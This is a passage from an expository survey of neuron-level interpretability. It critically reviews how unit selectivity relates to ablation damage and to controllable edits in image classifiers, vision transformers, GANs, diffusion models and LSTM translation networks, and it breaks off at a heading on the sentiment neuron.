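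Bau and colleagues afterwards compared importance with IoU and found that units among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units important for one class or none. Labels therefore carry some information about importance. But many classes shared the units with the clearest labels, so removing those units is more likely to cause side effects.

### Layers and pairs

Overall damage can also mislead when researchers compare units from different layers. Selectivity generally rises with depth, while removing a unit from an early layer usually does more damage. Suppose the units of an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and cause damage of 5, 6 and 7 when removed. The units of a later layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and cause damage of 1, 2 and 3. Within each layer, removing a more selective unit does more damage, but the Spearman correlation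 between selectivity and damage over all six units is −0.54. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues found this reversal in real networks. They used cumulative ablation, which removes units one after another in order of their score without restoring any, because removing a single unit from a network with redundant units often has no visible effect. When they ranked all units together, removing those with the least mutual information about the class did more damage than removing random ones. But when they ranked each layer separately, the units with the most information generally mattered most.

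Pooling data across layers can't fully explain the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and traced the correlation to the early ones. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found negative correlations within late layers as well, when they deleted single units from the two fully connected layers before the output in AlexNet and VGG-19 (*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*).

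| Study | Network and layer | Selectivity and overall damage within a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 networks, early layers | Negative |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 networks, later layers | No relationship |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, two late layers | −0.43 and −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, two late layers | −0.32 and −0.10 |
| Amjad and colleagues | Small networks whose units output zero for negative sums | Mostly positive |
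| Amjad and colleagues | Small networks with batch normalization | Unclear |

Some of the positive results may come from inactive units. Amjad and colleagues found that only about 70 of the 250 units in one layer were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify pictures, while removing all the others changed almost nothing. Any score that gives inactive units a zero would do well on this layer. In the next layer, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network failed completely, although 100 of those were enough for full accuracy.

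Kanda and colleagues examined 597 selective units in AlexNet whose removal lowered the overall loss. Removing such a unit typically raised the loss on the category it was selective for and lowered it on the others. The decrease is almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen units whose removal lowered the overall loss. The increase is more informative, because it shows that units that look harmful on average can still help with their own category. When the researchers deleted many units at once, the best-performing networks still contained a mixture of selective and less selective units.

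Removing units in pairs can reveal effects that single removals miss. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed pairs of units from a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 alone lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by over 80 points. Removing unit 19 alone lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of losses on the digit 1. Unit 19 was therefore easier to describe than unit 12 but less important overall.

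For some pairs, removing both units did more damage than the two separate removals combined. In one case, the network still classified sixes correctly after losing either unit, but misclassified more than half of them after losing both. Redundancy can explain this, as with units A and B on the forest photo. Improvements could also exceed the sum. Removing unit 5 alone raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 alone raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

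Testing every pair of units soon takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs. No score computed from one unit at a time can replace the test. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, two on-off units each have zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it, because the class depends only on whether their outputs differ.

A network damaged by the removal of units may be able to recover with more training. In separate tests, Meyes and colleagues also removed a quarter of the channels from each of two important layers of VGG-19. After one pass through the training images, the right class was among the network's five highest scores almost as often as before the removal, within one percentage point.

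### Information that can be read but isn't used

Researchers often look for important units with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts an image's class from a weighted sum of activations. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the groups of units from which a probe predicts the class well also matter to the network. They studied four convolutional networks, using 50 ImageNet classes for AlexNet and eight for each of the others.

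For each class and layer, researchers divided the units into 16 groups of equal size by selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity was the difference between a unit's average activation for the class and for other classes, and magnitude was its average activation overall. They trained a probe on each group, then removed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

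The probes worked well on groups of units that were much more active for the target class than for other classes, and on groups that were much less active for it. Removing the less active groups had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. The damage came mainly from removing the units that were both the most selective and the most active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing some other groups also did damage.

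This helps explain why the class selectivity index predicts damage so poorly. The index is roughly the first of Hayne and colleagues' two quantities divided by the second, so it doesn't reflect the size of either. A unit with means of 0.2 and 0 gets a perfect 1, while a unit with means of 6 and 2 gets 0.5, although removing the second unit changes the next layer's input far more.

Removing very active units changes a network more than removing quiet ones. Hayne and colleagues matched the number of units in each group but not how much the network changed, so some of the damage may come from the size of the change alone. The groups were also large, with 256 units each in AlexNet's widest layers, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of editing a handful of units.

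In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from three small image classifiers. They calculated the selectivity index of each unit twice, first from its activations and then from the losses in accuracy caused by removing it. Units that were selective by one measure were often not selective by the other. Meyes and colleagues compared the two measures mainly by eye, on coloured maps of the units, so this is weaker evidence than a correlation would be.

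### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch through a series of layers. Attention layers move information between patches, and they alternate with layers of ordinary units that process each patch separately.

Removing units from an image classifier can understate their effect, because later layers partly make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When they fixed all the units of one layer at their mean activations and let the later layers run as usual, accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they instead replaced only the units' contribution to the output through the later attention layers with its mean, accuracy was 29.6%. For any one unit, this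 contribution was significant on fewer than 2% of pictures, so an average over all pictures would hide most of its effect.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success for choosing units by selectivity in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They further trained an existing model of pictures, sound and text so that units with similar responses lay close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. They then suppressed the top 10% of the units that responded more to faces than to objects in the part of the model that processes pictures. The model almost completely stopped identifying faces, but mostly still recognised bodies, scenes and objects.

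Suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification nearly intact. Suppressing these units is a better control than suppressing random ones. But the extra training might have made the units easier to separate, so the result may not hold for ordinary vision transformers. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can run similar ablations in models without that training.

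In another vision transformer, selectivity did not identify the units through which noise harmed the output. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. They ran the model on clean and noisy versions of the same scene, then copied the clean activations of chosen units into the noisy run. Restoring 36 units selective for speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5% of the lost quality. Restoring 64 other units, chosen by attribution, recovered 44.1%. Attribution uses the network's gradients to estimate how much the change in each unit affects the result.

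The two sets differed in size and layer, but a comparison in deeper layers with equal numbers of units gave a similar result, 18.8% for attribution and −3.1% for selectivity. Consistent with the restoration results, fixing the 64 units at their means on clean images lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042, while control sets matched for layer and size of edit lowered it by less than 0.002. These results show that the units most responsive to a problem may be the wrong ones to edit to repair it. They are not a direct counterexample to the face result, because units that respond to noise need not carry information about the scene underneath.

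A third study, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), compared units' activation with their contribution to the output. It reports that ablating combinations of units chosen by contribution affected the target class more specifically than ablating combinations chosen by activation. In late layers, the most active features could contribute negatively to the class, which a score based only on activations can't show. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) adds that scoring units one at a time misses their joint effects, as the pairwise removals in the digit network also suggest.

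### Which claims conflict

The main findings of Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues are compatible. A unit's selectivity poorly predicts how removing it affects overall accuracy, but better predicts the effect on particular classes. Both can be true of the same unit, as the arithmetic for the bed unit shows. The first finding is relevant to shrinking a network without losing accuracy, and the second to removing one ability.

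Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units may be harmful, while Zhou and colleagues called them crucial for recognising specific classes. The removal experiments favour Zhou and colleagues' interpretation, but only for networks that already have such units.

It is still unclear how selectivity relates to overall damage within a single layer. Some studies found a positive relationship, some a negative one and some none, but they also differed in architecture, training method, selectivity score and the number of units removed at once, any of which could explain the disagreement. The most dramatic removals don't settle how useful selectivity is for planning an edit. The greedy search and the ski resort experiment both chose units by the damage their removal caused, and anyone who can measure that damage in advance doesn't need a selectivity score to find the units.

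## On-and-off experiments in image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a discriminator, which tries to tell those pictures from real photographs. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes training as a contest in which the discriminator learns to spot generated pictures and the generator learns to make ones that pass as real.

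Bau and colleagues explain that a tree unit in a generator is part of the computation that produces the image. It becomes active before there is any picture, so it cannot be detecting a tree the way a classifier's tree unit detects one in a photograph. Generators suit editing experiments well because researchers can see the effect of an edit and measure it in pixels.

### Forcing units on and off

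The experiments in *GAN Dissection* used Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. To test whether a set of units produces an object, the researchers did the following:

1. Find units whose activation maps match the object in generated pictures, using the IoU.
2. Set the chosen units to zero at chosen positions in their maps and generate the picture again.
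3. Set the same units to a high value at those positions and generate the picture a third time.
4. Use a segmentation model to measure how much of each edited picture shows the object.

The high value is roughly the unit's mean activation at positions where the object is present. Most edits were to layer4, which has 512 units. In the church generator, each layer4 unit's map has 8 × 8 positions and the finished picture has 256 × 256 pixels, so one position corresponds to a block of about 32 × 32 pixels.

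The average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on an object $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})],$$

where $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures with the units forced on and ablated, $s_c$ marks where the object appears, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the object's usual share of the picture, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

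Suppose trees usually cover 20% of a picture, 50% when the units are forced on and 10% when they are ablated. The average causal effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, or 2 after dividing by the usual 0.20. Of those 40 percentage points, 30 come from forcing the units on and 10 from removing them. A set of units can therefore score well because it can make trees, even if the generator mostly makes them in other ways. For the removal experiments described below, Bau and colleagues reported only the share of the object's pixels that ablation removed.

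### Choosing a set by its effect

Objects usually depend on more than one unit, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead of testing them all, Bau and colleagues gave each unit $u$ a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. Ablation then multiplies the unit's activation by $1 - \alpha_u$, and forcing on moves the activation a fraction $\alpha_u$ of the way to its high value. An optimisation procedure looks for the dial settings that minimise

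$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2.$$

The first term rewards a large average causal effect. The second penalises high dials, so that only units that contribute enough keep them.

Each dial starts at the unit's IoU with the object, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. The procedure then repeatedly samples pictures and positions and adjusts the dials slightly to improve the result. Half of the sampled positions show the object. At the other half, the object is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer took its high value. Without this restriction, most of the positions sampled in a search for door units would be sky and grass, where doors never appear. Finally, the researchers keep the 20 units with the highest dials.

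In the church generator, ablating units chosen this way removed more of the trees than ablating the same number of units with the highest IoU. This is expected, since the procedure maximises a quantity that includes removal. The procedure also depends on selectivity, because the dials start from the IoU scores. Still, the gap means that the units that best match trees are not quite the units that contribute most to producing them.

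The later experiment, in which removing 20 units cut the tree area by 53.3%, is a cleaner test of selectivity than the ski resort experiment, where Bau and colleagues measured the damage before choosing units. They chose the tree units by IoU alone, so knowing what the units matched was enough to plan the edit.

Removing the trees also made walls and windows appear where the trees had stood. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. Later layers may instead fill the space with whatever suits the surroundings once the signal for a tree is gone. Either process would produce the same picture, so the experiment can't show which one occurred.

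### Objects that would not go away

Some objects were much harder to remove than others. Across 1,000 pictures of conference rooms, ablating 20 units chosen for their effect erased most of the people, curtains or windows. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them.

The same object could also be easy to remove in one type of scene and hard in another. Windows disappeared from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were about as hard to remove as tables were in conference rooms. In some scenes they shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove when it is optional in the training photographs. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, for example, so the generator never had to learn to draw one without them.

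That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is also plausible, which is that conference chairs survive because enough of their units remain. The researchers always removed 20 units, while the number of units that match an object varies widely. One layer of their dining room generator had 31 units for tables and table parts, and one layer of their living room generator had 65 for sofas. Removing 20 sofa units would leave at least 45, and the same may be true of conference chairs if they have as many units as sofas. Removing larger sets would help separate the two explanations, since chairs that the generator cannot leave out should persist until the whole picture breaks down.

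A window unit in a kitchen generator gives direct evidence of redundancy. Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated kitchens with large windows, covering more than 5% of the picture, with 800 kitchens without them. Unit 314 was usually more active in the first group, and a threshold on its highest activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a kitchen would have a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while the unit's activation was at or near zero. Other units must have produced those windows, so ablating unit 314 could not have removed them.

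The choice of layer matters too. In a living room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Many appeared in layers 4 to 7, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. To remove a sofa from a generated room, it therefore makes sense to look for units in the middle layers. In the VGG-16 classifier, by contrast, object units were most common in the last convolutional layer.

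### Where a door can appear

Researchers can test whether units are enough to produce an object by forcing them on. Bau and colleagues took the 20 units in the church generator with the highest IoU for doors and set each to its top-1% threshold at a single position. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels.

The same edit produced different doors in different places, each with a size and style that suited the building. It easily added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. An earlier version of the experiment, in *GAN Dissection*, chose the door units by their effect and showed the same pattern. In that version, some of the added door pixels came from enlarging an existing door.

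Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers to find out where the effect was lost. The initial change was the same everywhere, and it grew through the network, peaking at layer 12. By layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore amplify or suppress the edit depending on what surrounds it, although the researchers could not explain how.

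Because the effect depends on place, a single average can hide where it occurs. If forcing the door units on added 30 points of door area at one position in 20 and nothing elsewhere, the average over all positions would be 1.5 points, the same as if it added 1.5 points at every position. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by also reporting the effect separately for each kind of background.

GANPaint is a painting program based on this method. Its creators describe it as one of the first image editors built on a GAN. On the project's website, each button, such as "door" or "brick", controls 20 units. Drawing forces those units on at the positions under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example, a user paints a dome onto a church, and the dome replaces the steeple. The generator works out the pixels, so the result usually looks realistic, but the user cannot force the generator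 to put a door in the sky.

### Repairing faulty pictures

Ablation can also remove artifacts, the obvious distortions that sometimes appear in pictures produced by GANs. For each of the 512 units in one layer, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 in which the unit was most active. They picked 20 units because these pictures had noticeable artifacts, not because the units matched a named concept such as "tree" or "door". The selection took about ten minutes.

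They then ablated the 20 units and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated pictures are closer to those of real photographs. Bau and colleagues also tried picking units automatically. For each unit, they generated 200,000 pictures and calculated the FID of the 10,000 in which the unit was most active. The 20 units with the highest FIDs included 10 of the 20 that people had picked.

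| Units ablated | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 units picked by eye | 27.14 |
| 20 units picked automatically | 27.6 |
| Both sets together, 30 units | 26.1 |

People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. When random units were edited instead, the rate was 49.9%, about what guessing would give.

Ablating either set of 20 units improves the pictures by almost the same amount, although the sets have only ten units in common. Perhaps ablating those ten causes most of the improvement, or perhaps ablating many other sets would work about as well. Ablating only the shared units would show which explanation is right.

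The researchers tested the repair on 10,000 pictures in which the artifact units were highly active, so the FID figures describe the worst pictures rather than typical ones. This also makes the random control easy to outperform, because the pictures were not chosen for high activity in the random units.

These figures come from the 2018 preprint of *GAN Dissection*. Bau, Zhu and colleagues also reported results in an abstract for a later talk on the same work, *On the Units of GANs* (2019). There they give an FID of 52.87 before the repair, 32.11 after it and 52.27 with random units ablated, along with a human preference of 79.0%. They don't explain the difference from the preprint, but FID improved by a similar proportion in both, 37% in the preprint and 39% in the abstract.

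Finding artifact units automatically still needed a large set of real photographs and a separate network to calculate the FID. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2022) tried to find them without either.

### Single style channels

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, converts its random numbers into style parameters, each of which controls how strongly one channel varies across the whole picture. The version that makes 1024 × 1024 pixel pictures has 9,088 of these parameters. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2021) raised or lowered them one at a time, which changes a channel's strength without setting its activation to a fixed value.

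Wu and colleagues found useful channels in two ways. The first measures which pixels change when a parameter changes slightly, and compares the most affected area with regions such as hair or mouth. They counted a channel as local if the same region matched best in most of 1,000 pictures and the second most common region matched best in at most half as many. Of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps in a face generator, 1,871 passed. The generator's other 3,040 parameters control the conversion to colour and affected the whole picture. This method directly measures the effects of changing a channel, so it doesn't test selectivity.

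The second method is much closer to a selectivity score. The researchers collect pictures with an attribute, such as grey hair, and express each style parameter as the number of standard deviations it lies from its average over all generated pictures. If $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values for channel $u$ among the examples, the channel's relevance is

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}.$$

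A channel that averages 2 standard deviations above normal in grey-haired portraits scores 4 if its spread is 0.5, but only 1 if its spread is 2.

Wu and colleagues ranked the channels for 26 attributes and checked the top 30 for each by eye. For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute on its own. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 attributes, or 54% of the 26. Grey hair, black hair and gender each had exactly one such channel. Ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none.

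This is a good result for a method that uses only example pictures. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples were enough to rank a channel known to control the feature among the top five more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only channels active in the relevant part of the face.

Wu and colleagues also measured side effects, using classifiers for other facial attributes. They compared their single channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, two methods that change many channels at once, and matched the size of the intended change. Editing gender, grey hair or lipstick with a single channel altered other attributes less. InterFaceGAN, for instance, added wrinkles along with grey hair. However, the comparison covers only these three attributes, all of which have a single-channel control. It leaves out "young" and "chubby", which an editor would need a combination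 of channels to change.

Editing a real photograph is harder because it requires first finding style parameters that reproduce the photograph. Searching directly for the best parameters gave the closest copy, but changing them produced unnatural artifacts. Wu and colleagues got better edits by training a second network to estimate the parameters and then refining its estimate for only 50 steps.

### Concept neurons in diffusion models

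Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for generating images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. An edit to the network can affect every step, and each step starts from the previous one's output, so small changes can build up.

The word "neuron" also changes meaning in much of this research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, use "concept neuron" for a single weight in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Their aim was to make the model draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. They defined a loss $L$ that is low when the model reproduces the subject without forgetting what other cats look like. Shrinking a weight $\theta$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by about

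$$-\varepsilon\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

so shrinking it helps if $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. Because the slope can change as the weight shrinks, Liu and colleagues added up this product at several values of the weight and chose those whose total exceeded a threshold.

Setting the chosen weights to zero made the subject appear, whereas ablating tree units in a GAN made trees disappear. Zeroing the weights for both a cat and a wooden pot let the model draw the two together. With some further training, it could put four subjects in one picture.

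The comparison Liu and colleagues draw between these weights and concept neurons in the human brain is misleading. They chose the weights by their estimated effect on the loss and never measured whether anything in the model responded to the subject. That particular cat was probably not in the model's original training data, so the model is unlikely to have had weights devoted to it. Choosing which weights to switch off is better understood as a form of training in which each weight either keeps its value or becomes zero.

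*ConceptPrune* (2024), by Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, comes closer to the idea of a selective unit. To remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, they ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat", and recorded the activations in its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They scored the weight from unit $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert,$$

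where $\lVert h_j \rVert$ is the overall size of the unit's activations. They set a weight to zero if its score on the Van Gogh prompts was among the highest for that output and was also higher than its score on the plain prompts.

The first condition includes the outgoing weight, which ordinary selectivity scores ignore. The second tests selectivity, because $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for both sets of prompts and cancels out, but the test is very weak, since a unit that is 1% more active for Van Gogh passes. For most concepts, weights chosen during the first 10 of 50 steps were enough, which suggests that styles and objects are determined early. Chavhan and colleagues report that zeroing about 0.12% of the model's weights removed artistic styles, objects or nudity, even when prompts were designed to bring the concept back.

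More recent work casts doubt on how specific such weights are. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the neurons selected for different prompts overlapped heavily, apparently because many of them help to make pictures of any kind. Its method therefore runs a varied set of other prompts to identify these general neurons, then excludes them. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that existing removal methods often remove the concept but lower picture quality. It attributes this to neurons that serve several concepts at once, and edits features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into more specific parts. Its comparison with older methods calls for some caution because it proposes a rival one, but the overlap between prompts also suggests that neurons are shared between concepts.

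*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) builds a map of concepts in which the strength of each link reflects how much the neurons for two concepts overlap. Before removing a concept, someone editing the model could use such a map to estimate which others the removal is likely to disturb.

Some behaviour is spread across too many neurons for a small edit to remove. *Finding NeMo* (2024) looked for neurons that make diffusion models reproduce pictures from their training data. Switching off a few usually stopped exact copying, but stopping the model from reusing a picture's general layout often took more. For a few prompts, the memorised content survived even with many neurons switched off across several layers.

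In a small experiment, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) halved the weights that carry the text prompt into the picture, and the model still produced cats almost as before. Rotating each neuron's weights independently, which changes their direction but not their overall size, badly damaged the pictures. The paper concludes that concepts depend more on the direction of a neuron's weights than on their size. But halving all the weights together preserves their proportions, so halving only the few that matter most for cats could still have a strong effect.

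## Value-setting experiments in translation and early language models

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried similar edits on networks that generate text. They set a unit to a chosen value and checked whether the wording changed. The networks were LSTMs, which process a text one piece at a time and keep a running summary of it in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each number is one unit. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have since replaced LSTMs almost everywhere. The LSTM results include an early and much-cited case of a unit that seemed to steer a network's output, although removing it seemed to change almost nothing.

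### Ranking units by their counterparts in other networks

A translation system of this kind has an encoder that reads the source sentence and produces a hidden state for each word, and a decoder that writes the translation from those states. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) looked for the encoder units that matter most to the translation. The first author is Anthony Bau, not the David Bau who led the work on network dissection and image generators.

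The researchers trained 18 networks on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English into English. They expected networks trained separately to develop similar units wherever the information was important. They therefore scored each unit by its closest match in any other network:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\,m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|,$$

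where $x_i^m$ is the activation of unit $i$ in network $m$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between two units' activations over the same text. The score needs no linguistic labels and doesn't involve the output.

To test the ranking, they ran the encoder, set the chosen units to zero for every word and let the decoder translate. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human translation. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 10% of the 500 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2 or 3. A related method ranked directions instead of single units, and erasing five of them lowered BLEU by 15 points. This suggests that much of the information the decoder needed was in combinations of units.

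The two highest-ranked units tracked a word's position in the sentence, which accounted for 92% and 88% of the variation in their activations. The third-ranked unit responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and the 15th responded to text inside brackets or quotation marks.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), a companion study by many of the same researchers, found an even larger gap in networks with about 2,000 encoder units. Erasing the top 50 units lowered scores by 15 to 20 points, compared with half a point for the bottom 50. The researchers also tried a simpler ranking, based on how much each unit's activations varied. Erasing units in that order did less damage, whether they started with the most or the least variable. This partly answers the concern that top-ranked units matter only because zeroing them is a bigger change.

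Dalvi and colleagues then ranked the units by something closer to selectivity. They trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the activations, and ranked units by the size of their weights in the classifier. Removing the top-ranked units first damaged English–French translation less than first removing the units most correlated across networks, but more than first removing the least correlated. Leavitt and Morcos cite the study as finding that removing units selective for linguistic features does more damage than removing less selective ones. The evidence for translation quality is slightly weaker, because the units that did little damage were those with poor matches in other networks, which were not necessarily the least selective.

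### Changing the tense of a verb

Erasing units can make a translation worse, but it doesn't let researchers choose what the translation says. Anthony Bau and colleagues wanted that control partly to reduce gender bias. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", but in 2018 Google Translate translated two matching Turkish sentences as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

Their procedure for changing a property such as tense, number or gender was as follows:

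1. Label the words in the source sentences and their translations with the property, using an automatic tagger, and match each source word to its translation.
2. For each encoder unit, measure how well its activation on the source word predicts the property of the translated word.
3. Choose the best unit or the best few, and set their activations on each word to be changed to a new value, $\alpha$.
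4. Translate again, and count a success if the source word now matches a word with the desired property.

The new value comes from two averages:

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

The paper defines $\mu_1$ as the unit's mean activation for the original property and $\mu_2$ as its mean for the target property, while $\beta$ controls the size of the edit. With these definitions, a positive $\beta$ moves the activation away from the target mean. Suppose a tense unit averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.6 on present-tense verbs, and the aim is to turn past into present. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives −0.4 + (−0.4 − 0.6) = −1.4, which is further from the present-tense mean than before. Setting $\beta = -1$ gives 0.6, the present-tense mean.

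The formula also works if the two labels are swapped, so that $\mu_1$ is the mean for the desired tense. Then $\beta = 0$ sets the unit to 0.6 and $\beta = 1$ overshoots to 1.6. In the published examples, the edits change the output in the intended direction. For instance, raising a unit that is more active on singular nouns turns plurals into singulars. The mistake is therefore probably in the definitions, not the experiment.

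Tense was the easiest property to change. In an English–Spanish network, the researchers edited only the unit that best predicted tense and reported results for the most successful value they tried.

| Edit | Past afterwards | Present afterwards | Both | Neither | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

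The original tense alone remained in only 7% of cases in the first row and 8% in the second. Most of the difference in success comes from the "neither" column, which counts cases where the verb no longer matched any word with a tense. These made up 25% of cases when changing past to present and 42% when changing present to past.

Anthony Bau and colleagues count these cases as partial successes because the edit erased the tense. Some of the translations may have had no tense even before the edit, since a translator can turn "supported" into a noun such as "support". The table doesn't include counts for unedited translations, so it's hard to tell how many of the 311 cases the edit caused.

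The edits lowered BLEU by about 2 points at the best success rate. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the human translations keep the original tense, so even a perfect edit would match them less well. BLEU therefore can't separate the intended change of tense from the side effects.

The researchers report no random-unit control for this test. Changing an arbitrary unit is unlikely to turn 67% of past-tense verbs into the present, so that result is fairly convincing even without the control. The "neither" cases are less convincing, because many kinds of disturbance could make a verb disappear.

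A unit could be useful for these edits without being a clean detector. The tense unit in an English–Arabic network had an F1 of only 0.66. Its activation was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held", but it was also weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos". The responses to nouns would have mattered if the researchers had ablated the unit everywhere, but they could not cause side effects because the researchers changed its activation only on the verb they wanted to edit.

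The researchers also looked for matching tense units in their other networks. They concluded that tense units emerge in networks that translate but not in those that only copy English. This seems too strong, because in one of the three copying networks, the closest match to the Arabic network's tense unit had an F1 of 0.51 and was that network's best predictor of tense. In the other two, the closest match couldn't predict tense at all.

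### Number, gender and nonsense

For some units, edits were useful only within a narrow range of values. One unit in the English–Spanish network was negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones. The researchers set it to different values on the word "parties" in "The interested parties".

| Value of the unit | Spanish output | Rough English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | "open particular" (plural) |
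| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | "interested observations" |
| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | "the interested parties" |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | "the interested party" |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | "interested question" |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | "great useful" (singular) |

At 0.125 the edit works very well. Only the activation on "parties" changed, but the decoder also made the article and adjective singular, much as the church generator matched each added door to its building's style. At 0.25 the noun is already wrong, and at 0.5 the phrase is nonsense. "Gran útil" is still singular, though, so an automatic tagger could count it as a success. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the meaning survived. Anthony Bau and colleagues also say they picked their example translations by hand.

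The researchers could set tense units to much larger values without spoiling the translation. In the examples, they used 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden state normally lies between −1 and 1, so the decoder could never have received such values in training. Even so, only the verb changed in the French translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", from "a appuyé" to "appuie". In Chinese, where verbs don't usually mark tense, the edit added an expression for an action in progress, so that the sentence meant "is supporting".

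Over the whole test, the best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, both achieved by editing the five best units for that property. Editing more units did not help. Anthony Bau and colleagues suggest that the network spreads number and gender over more units than it uses for tense.

Another explanation for the gender result is that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so changing it means finding a different noun. In one example, the feminine "Las partes interesadas" became "Los partidos interados", in which "partidos" usually means political parties and "interados" is not a Spanish word. In another, "Cuestiones" became "Temas", a reasonable synonym. Words for people are often easier to change, because Spanish has pairs such as "doctor" and "doctora". The 21% may therefore reflect the vocabulary of United Nations documents more than the network, and it is a poor estimate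 of how well the method would reduce bias about doctors and nurses.

The lack of a random-unit control also matters more for gender, because any edit that makes the decoder choose a different noun will sometimes produce one of the other gender. If a random edit replaced 40% of the nouns, and half of the replacements had the other gender, it would score 20%. MIT CSAIL's *Putting neural networks under the microscope*, a news article from the researchers' own laboratory, describes these experiments as preliminary.

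### The sentiment neuron

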